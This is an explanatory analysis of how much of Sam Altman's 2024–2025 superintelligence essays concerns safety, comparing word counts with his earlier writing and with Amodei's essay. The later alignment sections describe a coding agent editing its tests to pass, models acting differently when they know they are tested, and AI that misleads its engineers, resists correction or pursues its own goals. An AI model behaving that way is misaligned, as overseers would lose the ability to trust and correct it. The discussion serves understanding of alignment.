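# Safety clauses in Sam Altman's essays on superintelligence, 2024–2025

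## The four essays and the ideas behind them

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Between September 2024 and June 2025 he published four essays about where artificial intelligence is heading: *The Intelligence Age* (2024), *Reflections* (2025), *Three Observations* (2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). In them he promises cured diseases, cheap energy, a personal tutor for every child and much faster science. He also writes a little about what could go wrong, and his best-known line about it is "We do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally". A safety clause is a passage like this one, where Altman says that someone must achieve safety or alignment, keep it, or weigh it against something else.

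OpenAI was announced in December 2015 and started work a few weeks later. Altman described the early group in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) as "15 nerds sitting around". The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It was a research lab until November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, more or less as a demo, and then had to build a product company around it. In November 2023 the board fired Altman on a video call, but he returned within days. When he wrote *Reflections*, ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users. Altman is therefore forecasting the effects of something he sells, and several early readers of the essays wondered about that.

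### The terms

Altman concedes in *Three Observations* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "a weakly defined term". He uses it loosely to mean AI that handles complex problems at human level in many fields.

Superintelligence, the next level up, is AI far more capable than people across most fields. Altman uses the word often but doesn't define it in any of the four essays, so journalists have had to supply definitions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* used an earlier OpenAI phrase, "vastly smarter than humans". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, defined it as AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans. A system slightly better than the best human experts would meet the second definition but not the first.

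Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Altman sets a stricter standard in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wants a robust guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misalignment is the social media feed. Its algorithm is very good at predicting what will keep a person scrolling, but it uses those predictions in ways that work against what the same person wants in the long term.

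Iterative deployment means releasing AI in steps, so that developers and society learn from each release before the next one. OpenAI treats it as a safety method as well as a way of shipping products.

All four essays rely on the empirical idea of scaling. Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data, improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. In *Three Observations*, Altman says that a model's intelligence (I) is roughly equal to the logarithm of the resources (R) used to train and run it, or I ≈ k log R for some constant k. Multiplying R by ten therefore always adds the same amount to I. Increasing spending from $100 million to $1 billion brings only the same improvement as increasing it from $10 million to $100 million, at ten times the cost.

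Taken alone, the first observation implies diminishing returns, and so a reason to stop spending at some point. Altman adds two more. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, was a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. The third is that the social and economic value of intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that equal steps in I bring gains that grow faster than exponentially. This cancels the logarithm in the first observation, so value eventually rises faster than R. A tenfold increase in spending then returns more than tenfold, and Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

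To support the price claim, he cites a roughly 150-fold drop in price per token (the small chunk of text that models read and write) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, a much faster fall than his own rule predicts. He offers no figures for the super-exponential claim, which the investment argument mostly depends on. Scaling in this sense predicts how capable a model will be, but not what it will pursue.

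### The essays in order

*The Intelligence Age* appeared on 23 September 2024, on its own web page. OpenAI had just released o1, a model built to reason through problems at length, and was reportedly raising $6 billion to $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. VentureBeat reported that some readers saw the essay as a way to secure that money. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler called the timing arguably the most interesting thing about the essay and considered several explanations, including the funding round, the o1 launch and Altman simply having some free time. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* pointed out that Altman himself didn't say what prompted the essay.

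In "The Intelligence Age", published on September 23, 2024, Altman mainly argues that deep learning worked, that it keeps improving with scale, and that superintelligence may therefore arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from publication is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. He expects unimaginable prosperity to follow if the world builds enough chips and power plants. If it builds too few, he expects wars over AI and expects it to become mostly a tool for the rich.

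The essay never uses the words "safety" or "alignment". Altman comes closest about three quarters of the way through, when he says that people owe it to themselves to work out "how to navigate the risks in front of us", without naming any. In the second-to-last paragraph he adds that there will be downsides and that work on minimizing harms should start now. His one example there is the labor market, and he isn't very worried about it. Losey (2024), a lawyer who reprinted nearly the whole text with a running commentary, admired much of it but called this part lip service.

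*Reflections* is timestamped 01:37 UTC on 6 January 2025, which was the evening of 5 January in the United States. ChatGPT's second anniversary had passed a little over a month before, and the new year had put Altman in a reflective mood. He also thanks the journalist Josh Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this". According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Sits Down With Bloomberg Businessweek*, from the Bloomberg podcast Big Take, Tyrangiel had interviewed Altman at length about the two years since ChatGPT and the year since his firing.

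Much of the essay is memoir, a good part of it about Altman's firing, which he calls "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". Near the end, he announces that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and is turning its aim to superintelligence. The main safety clause is in the paragraph directly before this announcement, where Altman writes that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, giving society time to adapt, and that OpenAI believes in being a world leader in safety and alignment research. A second, vaguer clause, a few lines from the end, refers to the need "to act with great care, while still maximizing broad benefit and empowerment".

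Altman posted *Three Observations* on Sunday 9 February 2025. The AI Action Summit, a gathering of governments and companies in Paris, opened the next day, and he was due to speak on its sidelines, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will be costly to build*. OpenAI ran its first Super Bowl commercial the same Sunday, a one-minute history of technology from the wheel to the internet. Laptop Mag's *AI took over the Super Bowl* (2025) gives the commercial's title as "The Intelligence Age".

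The three observations concern scaling, price and value. Altman builds on them to imagine AI agents as junior coworkers, perhaps a million of them, in every field of knowledge work. The safety clauses come in two consecutive paragraphs in the second half. In one, Altman accepts "a balance between safety and individual empowerment that will require trade-offs". In the other, he grants that some limits for the sake of AGI safety will be unpopular, but says OpenAI means to lean towards empowerment. This is the only one of the four essays in which Altman presents safety as competing with another good.

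*The Gentle Singularity* followed on 10 June 2025. Its title refers to the singularity, an old name for the point where machine intelligence drives change too fast for anyone to foresee what comes after. The analyst firm Constellation Research (2025) reported in *OpenAI: New models, and chasing Altman's superintelligence dream* that, in the week the essay came out, OpenAI released o3-pro, which it called its most capable model yet, and cut the price of the older o3 by 80 percent.

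Altman writes that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that it feels milder than people expected. Researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", where AI helps to build better AI. He predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the essay's opening claim set off a heated argument on social media. Less than a year later, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and summed up its thesis as "AI is all upside".

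Early in the essay, Altman warns that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. In the last quarter, he writes about solving the safety issues "technically and societally", a phrase that appears nowhere else in the four essays. In the same sentence, he turns to the importance of giving everyone access to superintelligence. He then lists two steps in order, first solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands.

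Altman published a second year-end reflection, *Ten years*, six months later, on 11 December 2025. He calls iterative deployment one of OpenAI's best decisions ever and says the company is "almost certain" to build superintelligence within ten more years. This outer date is later than the few thousand days he gave in 2024, but he is far more confident in it; in 2024 he said only that superintelligence was possible on that schedule. His forward-looking safety clause is a single sentence saying that the world has done "a good job so far" of mitigating the downsides and that "we need to work to keep doing that".

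### Whose voice this is

The four essays are on Altman's own website, while *Ten years* is on OpenAI's. VentureBeat took his use of his own site for *The Intelligence Age* as a sign that he was giving his opinion rather than an official company position. In *Reflections*, he does speak of "some personal thoughts". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), however, reported *Three Observations* as an account of what "his company intends".

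The second reading has more support. *Three Observations* opens with OpenAI's mission statement, which Altman calls "Our mission". He thanks three members of OpenAI's staff, Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, for reviewing drafts. In a footnote, he says that his use of "AGI" does not alter the definitions in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its partner and investor, a clarification that a purely personal essay would not need. Altman has also long used the blog for company announcements. Writing as "we", he presented the image generator DALL·E 2 there in 2022, the model GPT-4o in 2024 and the video app Sora in 2025.

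OpenAI has used the essays in its own policy documents. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy blueprint published in January, draws on *The Intelligence Age* with the words "as our CEO Sam Altman has written". Two months later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, did the same in the company's submission to the White House on a national AI plan. He also listed three "scaling principles", within five weeks of Altman's February blog post. The first two are that post's observations on scaling and price, in places word for word, and the first also includes its claim about super-exponential value. The third is new and concerns how quickly AI overtakes people on standard tests.

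In *The Gentle Singularity*, "we" does not always mean the same group. "We are past the event horizon" must mean humanity. Near the end, Altman writes "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI)", and one paragraph later "we are a superintelligence research company", which can only mean OpenAI. The safety clause, "We do need to solve the safety issues", comes before both clarifications and could be a promise by OpenAI, a task for the whole industry or a remark about humanity.

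Altman followed *Ten years* with a similar piece on the company's site, *Our principles*, published in April 2026 under his name alone. OpenAI does label some writing as personal. In August it started a staff blog, again under the name Intelligence Age, and *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opened with a notice that the posts give their authors' views, not the organization's positions. Altman put no such notice on his four essays. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, has the byline "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI".

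## How much of each essay is about risk

Two word counts give an idea of how short Altman's safety clauses are. The strict count includes every sentence about AI safety or alignment. The wide count adds every sentence in which Altman states some other harm, risk or needed precaution, such as lost jobs or growing inequality. Both counts include the full sentence, even if only half of it is about risk. They exclude acknowledgements and footnotes, which matters most for *Reflections*, where a long footnote thanks two friends who helped Altman through his firing.

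| Essay | Words | Strict count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) | about 1,100 | 0 (0%) | 164 (15%) |
| *Reflections* (January 2025) | 1,571 | 95 (6%) | 129 (8%) |
| *Three Observations* (February 2025) | 1,233 | 105 (9%) | 174 (14%) |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | 1,742 | 162 (9%) | 260 (15%) |
| All four | about 5,646 | 362 (6%) | 727 (13%) |

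These are hand counts, so a recount could easily move a figure by a few words. The bigger uncertainty is which sentences belong.

The strict count for *The Intelligence Age* is zero, but a generous reader could raise it to 62 words, or 6%, by including two sentences that arguably cover AI safety among other things. One is about navigating risks (35 words) and the other about minimizing AI's harms (27 words). The other sentences in the wide count are harder to include. One (27 words) is about the wars and inequality that would follow from building too few chips, which is a harm from having too little AI. Another (17 words) mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges" without elaborating. The longest (58 words) is about the labor market, and 35 of its words explain why Altman isn't worried. Losey agrees with Altman about jobs, but still thought the topic was something of a straw man that let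 Altman avoid more difficult issues.

In *Reflections*, the strict count includes one paragraph of three sentences, and the wide count adds only the later sentence about acting "with great care". Neither count includes a borderline sentence in which Altman recalls that OpenAI expected the demo that became ChatGPT to help make its models "better and safer", because the sentence mostly explains a product decision. Including it would bring the essay's count to 120 words, or 8%. In *Three Observations*, the strict count includes two sentences, of 37 and 68 words, and the wide count adds 69 words on equality and the balance of power between capital and labor.

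### The June 2025 essay, sentence by sentence

*The Gentle Singularity* has the most safety text of the four, in absolute terms and (just) as a share. Seven of its sentences count.

| What the sentence is about | Words | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users | 43 | strict |
| Solving the safety issues, then distributing access widely | 26 | strict |
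| Step one, solving the alignment problem | 71 | strict |
| Starting a conversation about broad bounds and collective alignment | 22 | strict |
| Whole classes of jobs going away | 42 | wide only |
| "Serious challenges" alongside huge upsides | 11 | wide only |
| Mistakes, and things that "will go really wrong" | 45 | wide only |

The first four add up to 162 words and all seven to 260.

Step one makes up almost half of the strict count, but 43 of its 71 words are a parenthesis about social media feeds. Altman defines the alignment problem and asks for its solution in the other 28. The "technically and societally" clause has 11 words, or 0.6% of the essay, and the other 15 words of its sentence are about access. For comparison, an earlier aside on how much electricity and water a ChatGPT query uses has 56 words.

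Two more sentences could have gone into the wide count. In one, Altman calls for superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and in the other he mentions the broad bounds on use that society has to decide on. Both are at least partly precautions, but they are mainly about cheap access and user freedom. Including them would bring the wide count to 295 words, or 17%.

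### Counting clauses instead of sentences

Counting whole sentences overstates how much Altman writes about safety, because he tends to put a safety clause and something else in the same sentence. A narrower count includes only the clauses about safety or alignment.

| Essay | Whole sentences | Clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Age* | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| *Reflections* | 95 (6%) | 82 (5%) |
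| *Three Observations* | 105 (9%) | 38 (3%) |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | 162 (9%) | 62 (4%), or 105 (6%) with the social media example |
| All four | 362 (6%) | 182 (3%), or 225 (4%) with the social media example |

The safety word count for *Three Observations* falls by almost two thirds. In the shorter of its two sentences, 24 of the 37 words are about giving people more control over the technology. In the longer one, 18 words argue for leaning towards empowerment and another 25 warn about authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. Much of the essay's safety text under the strict count is therefore an argument for giving more weight to something other than safety. The count for *Reflections* hardly changes, since two of its three sentences are entirely about safety.

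By whole sentences, the strict share rises with every essay, from 0% to 6.0%, 8.5% and 9.3%. This rise depends on what is counted and how, so it is weak evidence that Altman was growing more concerned as superintelligence got closer. By clauses, the shares are 0%, 5.2%, 3.1% and 3.6%, and *Reflections* has a higher share than both later essays unless the social media example is included. Leaving out that example also lowers the whole-sentence share for June 2025 to 6.8%, below February's. Counting the two borderline sentences in *The Intelligence Age* nearly eliminates the first increase, from 0% to 6.0%.

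The next piece in the series breaks the pattern under the original rule as well. *Ten years*, from December 2025, has about 980 words, of which 43 (4%) fall under the strict count and 67 (7%) under the wide count. Both sentences in the strict count are about past work. In one, Altman says that OpenAI pioneered technical work on making AI "safe and robust in a practical way". In the other, he recalls a 2017 result in which the company trained an AI system on human preferences, "showing a rudimentary path to aligning an AI with human values". The essay's only sentence about future precautions refers to "downsides" in general, so it falls only under the wide count.

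Risk makes up a small share of the four essays combined by every count, from 3% on the narrowest reading to 13% on the widest.

### What Altman wrote about risk before 2024

Whether 6% is a small share depends on what one would expect, and the fairest guide is probably Altman's own earlier writing.

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published two blog posts called *Machine intelligence*. A reader who was surprised that so few people knew them later reprinted them on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. Altman starts the first post by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but much less likely to kill everyone.

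Altman argues in the post that a very capable system could remove humanity without ill will, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Most goals it might have could make use of resources that people are using, and some, like self-preservation, might go better with no people around. He adds that programs often reach their goals in ways their makers didn't predict, which he says he learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. He writes that it "may not be possible" for people to survive the arrival of such a system.

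The second post is about regulation. Altman wants governments to look for groups that are training such systems, and companies to show regulators periodically what their systems can do. Past some level of capability, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He isn't optimistic that this would stop anything except accidents. He also wants a lot of money for safety research. He mentions the upside, but says "in my opinion it is not the default case". By the same strict rule, about 1,390 of the roughly 2,180 words in the two posts (64%) are about safety.

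One commenter on the LessWrong reprint called the posts honest, particularly because Altman had no financial or reputational stake in AGI yet. That is reasonable for 2015, but it doesn't explain what he wrote in 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published under Altman's name in February 2023, is the closest in subject to the four essays of all his earlier pieces. It promises abundance and faster science, and it recommends gradual release and a lot of discretion for users within wide bounds. About 44% of the text, roughly 690 of 1,575 words, is about safety. Altman writes that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious and that he would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". He says that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world",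 and he promises to change the company's release plans if the dangers come to outweigh the benefits. He also asks for independent audits before new systems are released and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run.

In May 2023 he followed this with *Governance of superintelligence*, written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) write that "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive". They propose that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also want an international authority for superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems and restrict their release. They call the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe "an open research question".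 About 420 of the statement's 810 words, or 52%, are strict safety text.

Those 420 words are more than the strict total for all four later essays, in a statement shorter than any of them.

Safety text is harder to separate from other text in the 2023 documents, where a sentence on public oversight might or might not count. But only a very large error would close the gap. Excluding a third of the words in the strict count for *Planning for AGI and beyond* would still leave 29%, about three times the highest figure for any of the four essays.

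Altman's wording about risk changed too. In the four essays, he never mentions existential risk or human extinction, and the worst effect he attributes to misalignment is "a great deal of negative impact". The way he writes about people merging with machines shifted similarly, but less. In 2015, "the human/machine merge" was his most optimistic version of living alongside superhuman AI, and something to work out later. By June 2025, "the merge happens slowly" was part of his account of how the singularity unfolds.

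The word counts don't show why he changed. He may have come to think the danger was smaller, which fits his remark in *Ten years* that the world has done "a good job so far." Or he may have been writing for a different audience, or decided that talk of extinction no longer suited a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Amodei's essay on the same future

At the end of the 2015 posts, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". This is Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Amodei published his own optimistic essay in October 2024, the month after *The Intelligence Age*.

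Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI might do for health, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after it becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Much of this is as hopeful as anything in Altman's essays. Amodei first explains that he is leaving out the risks of AI, though he says he thinks and talks about them a lot and calls them "the only thing standing between us and" a very good future. The essay then sketches what the world could look like "if everything goes right".

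Amodei also explains why he normally talks about risks rather than benefits. Market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, he argues, while people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. He also worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and that grand or science-fiction talk puts people off. The explanation takes about 460 words, more than the strict count for Altman's four essays combined, although a good part of it is about tone. Later, he considers whether a powerful AI would break laws or harm people to get results. He answers that an aligned AI wouldn't want to, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

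A strict count of Amodei's essay would probably give a low percentage too, since so much of it is about biology and economics, which is a good reason not to rely on percentages alone. But Amodei tells readers that *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes the good case and that he thinks there are bad ones. Altman writes forecasts, such as that living through the singularity will probably "feel impressive but manageable", and includes solving alignment as one item in the forecast. A reader could easily conclude that solving alignment is routine.

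Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't think this difference amounts to much. In *Thanks For the Memos*, his long review of *The Gentle Singularity*, he says both essays spend most of their time dismissing the important concerns about how to reach such a future and whether people want it. He calls the result "basically wish fulfillment". This seems a little hard on Amodei, who at least tells his readers where the concerns are, though stating an assumption doesn't make it true.

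In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described his earlier essay as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed" and turned to the risks themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, puts its length at more than three times that of Altman's four essays together. Altman's closest equivalent is probably the statement he and Brockman signed with OpenAI in November 2026, more than 17 months after *The Gentle Singularity*. Its second sentence mentions limits on superintelligence.

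### Whether an essay is the wrong place to look

One objection to these counts is that a short essay about the 2030s is not a safety plan. Readers don't expect it to include test procedures, and OpenAI publishes its safety work separately. Losey made part of this case even while criticizing *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that Altman could have discussed much darker problems than unemployment, but that doing so "would have destroyed the tone of his intentionally feel good article".

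OpenAI has said plenty about risk outside the essays, so the 6% does not show that the company has nothing to say on the subject. In September 2026, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out a much darker position than anything in the essays. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to.

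The reply explains the 6% itself less well. Length can't be the reason, since *Governance of superintelligence* is so short that *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised most people to read it in full. A statement on governance is bound to be about risk, but *Planning for AGI and beyond* is a general piece about the same hopes as the later essays, and its strict share is still more than four times that of *The Gentle Singularity*. An essay can also refer to a safety plan in a single sentence, as Amodei's opening shows, yet Altman doesn't name a safety document, a test or a research result in any of the four. The closest he comes is the general commitment to safety and alignment research in *Reflections*.

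The 2026 statements from Pachocki and Altman also came more than a year after the last of the four essays, published in June 2025. They show how OpenAI talked about risk once the systems were much stronger.

A better version of the objection is based on the essays' purpose. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that strongly favors growth and technology, treats the June 2025 essay as a serious piece "meant to inform and also persuade", with the persuasion starting in the essay's title. On this reading, Altman was trying to calm people down, so he naturally kept the alarming parts short. That may well be right, and it would explain the low share, but the share would still be a choice about what to tell a large public, most of whom will never open a technical safety report.

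### The charge that the essays are all upside

Ars Technica summed up the June 2025 essay as "all upside" and joked that asking Altman about downsides would be a trick question, because in his telling people quickly get used to everything. The artist Ben Grosser made a similar point about *The Intelligence Age* by blacking out most of a printout, leaving little except phrases such as "dramatically more" and "much more".

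Taken literally, the charge that Altman leaves out the dangers is false. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs will go away and that "some things will go really wrong", and he gives 260 words to harms, risks and precautions. In its report on *The Intelligence Age*, heise online noted in the second introductory sentence that he "also mentions possible downsides". The earliest press criticism wasn't mainly about missing dangers, either. In *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), published two days after *The Intelligence Age*, Axios complained that he was describing a bright future while the AI of the day still made things up, behaved unpredictably and was expensive to run.

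The charge still has some merit. Five of the seven risk sentences in *The Gentle Singularity* pair a harm or precaution with a benefit or reassurance. Altman writes that jobs will disappear, "but on the other hand" the world will get much richer, and that people will make plenty of mistakes but will "learn and adapt quickly". He writes that a small new capability can do a lot of good and a small misalignment a lot of harm. The "serious challenges" come "along with the huge upsides", and in another sentence he moves from the safety issues to the importance of wide access. Three of the five risk sentences in *The Intelligence Age* have the same kind of pairing.

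Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore more accurate than Ars Technica's. He thanked Altman for the essay and said that it "contained much that was good", but complained that Altman mentions the problems and then treats them as if they will resolve themselves. The essay closes with the wish that humanity may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which he read as close to a request that nobody worry or regulate.

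The two sentences in the June essay without any such softening are both about alignment. In one, Altman asks for a conversation about "collective alignment". The other is the first step of his path, which Mowshowitz summarized as "Solve Alignment".

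## The technical condition: solving alignment

The first step on Altman's path in *The Gentle Singularity* is to solve the alignment problem, which he defines in none of the other three essays. Altman writes that people must be able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". This sets four requirements: the guarantee must hold up under pressure, the systems must learn the right aims as well as act on them, the aims must be collective, and the wants behind them must be real and long-term. Each is hard by itself, and a developer must meet all four to satisfy the definition.

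### A robust guarantee

Most evidence that an AI system is safe comes from testing, which can support only a limited guarantee. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, n clean tests give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people each use the system once a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 150,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would require 1.5 billion clean tests.

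The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, which is probably the weaker assumption for very capable AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As systems get smarter, he explains, they work in settings less like those they trained in, and it can be hard to be sure how they will act there. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A million clean tests would be weak evidence of this if the system could tell it was being tested.

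A mathematical guarantee is out of reach for now. The nearest practical substitute is probably a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or release. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy models unless it can make a credible safety case that people can control and monitor them and that they are aligned with human intent. "Credible" is a lower standard than "robustly guarantee", but developers might be able to meet it.

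### Learning the right aim

A system can act well without having learned the right aim. For example, a developer might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. As long as writing correct code is the only way to pass, an agent that aims to write correct code and one that aims only to pass the tests will behave identically and earn the same reward. Once they find out that they can edit the tests, the second agent may do that instead. A system can also have a decent aim but act badly because it misjudges the consequences.

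Pachocki describes two kinds of training that developers now use to instill good aims. The first rewards a system for following a written set of principles, usually with another AI doing the grading. He says this can be very effective in the average case but can also be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. The second builds on what the system learned from the text in its initial training, for example by adding texts chosen to encourage good behavior. But when developers later push the same system to reach very difficult goals, it may learn to rationalize, twisting thoughts that look aligned until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

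He also separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, from value alignment, whether it sticks to general principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Altman's definition requires value alignment. An agent that faithfully carries out every request from its user has goal alignment, but it could still do a lot of harm to everyone else.

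### What people want collectively

Even a perfectly obedient and well-meaning system would need to know what "we collectively" want, and a group may not have a clear collective wish even when each member's wishes are clear. Suppose three people must decide what an AI assistant should do when a user asks for help with something that looks bad for the user. The assistant could obey (A), warn the user and then obey (B), or refuse (C).

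| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A (obey) | B (warn) | C (refuse) |
| Person 2 | B (warn) | C (refuse) | A (obey) |
| Person 3 | C (refuse) | A (obey) | B (warn) |

None of these rankings is strange. Person 3, for instance, would prefer that the assistant refuse, but thinks that if it does help, it shouldn't lecture people.

When they vote on the options two at a time, A beats B because persons 1 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C because persons 1 and 2 prefer it. A consistent group would then prefer A to C, but persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority ranks obeying above warning, warning above refusing, and refusing above obeying. Whichever option the assistant follows, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

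Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with A against C makes B the winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can always meet three reasonable conditions: the method respects unanimous preferences, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way.

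Cycles aren't inevitable. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6%) produce a cycle. People can also state how strongly they feel instead of just ranking the options. This gets rid of the cycle, but somebody has to decide how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. So collective alignment may still be possible, but "what we collectively want" depends partly on the rule for combining wishes, and Altman doesn't give one.

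Altman seems to know that something is missing. At the end of step two, he asks the world to start a conversation about "how we define collective alignment", and OpenAI has since asked members of the public how its models should behave. But step one already requires a guarantee about what people collectively want, so if it is read literally, nobody can finish it until the world has settled that definition.

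Step two offers a partial way out by giving users a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society decides on. In the example, each person could set their own assistant to A, B or C, and the group would not need a ranking. This works for choices that mostly affect the user, but not when one person's AI affects other people. In those cases, society would have to set the bounds.

### What people really want

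In Altman's definition, "really" and "over the long-term" are there to rule out disasters caused by granting a request too literally. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) applies the story to a badly thought-out instruction given to an advanced AI, with potentially disastrous results. A system that meets Altman's definition would have known that Midas wanted to stay alive as well as become rich.

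Developers have very little data on people's long-term wants. A company can record within seconds whether somebody clicks on an answer or rates it highly, but whether the answer was good for them may not be clear for years, by which time the company will have replaced the model several times. People's wants also change, and an AI that millions of people talk to every day could help change them. A system might then score well by teaching people to want things that are easy to provide.

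A less obvious problem with asking an AI to follow what people really want is that it sometimes has to go against what they say. A user may be glad when an assistant talks them out of a bad investment. But suppose the user tells the system to stop, and it concludes that the user, on reflection, wouldn't want it to stop. A system with an excellent understanding of people might usually be right about this, but people could no longer reliably correct it. Altman doesn't say whether the deeper preference or the instruction should take priority.

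### The social media example

Altman's only example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which illustrates well how short-term preferences can conflict with long-term ones. Nearly every reader has scrolled for longer than they meant to, and feeds harm users while working as their designers intended. Mowshowitz, who criticizes most of the essay, calls feeds "a highly helpful example and intuition pump".

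Mowshowitz says that social media feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them. People already know how to build a feed that serves its users far better, and why companies don't do it. So Altman's example of an unsolved technical problem is mostly a problem of business incentives, and a breakthrough in alignment research wouldn't fix it unless the companies chose to use it. Mowshowitz adds that even a feed that fitted each user's true preferences might not be what people collectively want, for example if it were so good that they made fewer friends.

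The example's larger weakness is that it leaves out what researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly fear, which is a system that misleads its engineers about what it is doing, tries to stop them from changing it, or pursues plans of its own. A feed ranks posts and does none of these things. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals of its own, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that with anything like current methods the expected outcome is human extinction. Even if this forecast is much too gloomy, it describes a different kind of failure from too much scrolling. A company can fix a feed's algorithm after ten years of harm, but it may not get the chance to fix a system that resists correction.

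OpenAI already had a broader idea of misalignment. An earlier company document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, includes AI that might "undermine human control" among its examples. In his 2015 blog posts, Altman had described systems that might do better with no people around. More recently, in *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI asks readers to be open to risks that "do not originate with malicious humans". Altman may have chosen the feed as his example because it is familiar and not frightening, which would suit the rest of the essay, but a reader new to the word "alignment" would get a rather mild idea of the problem.

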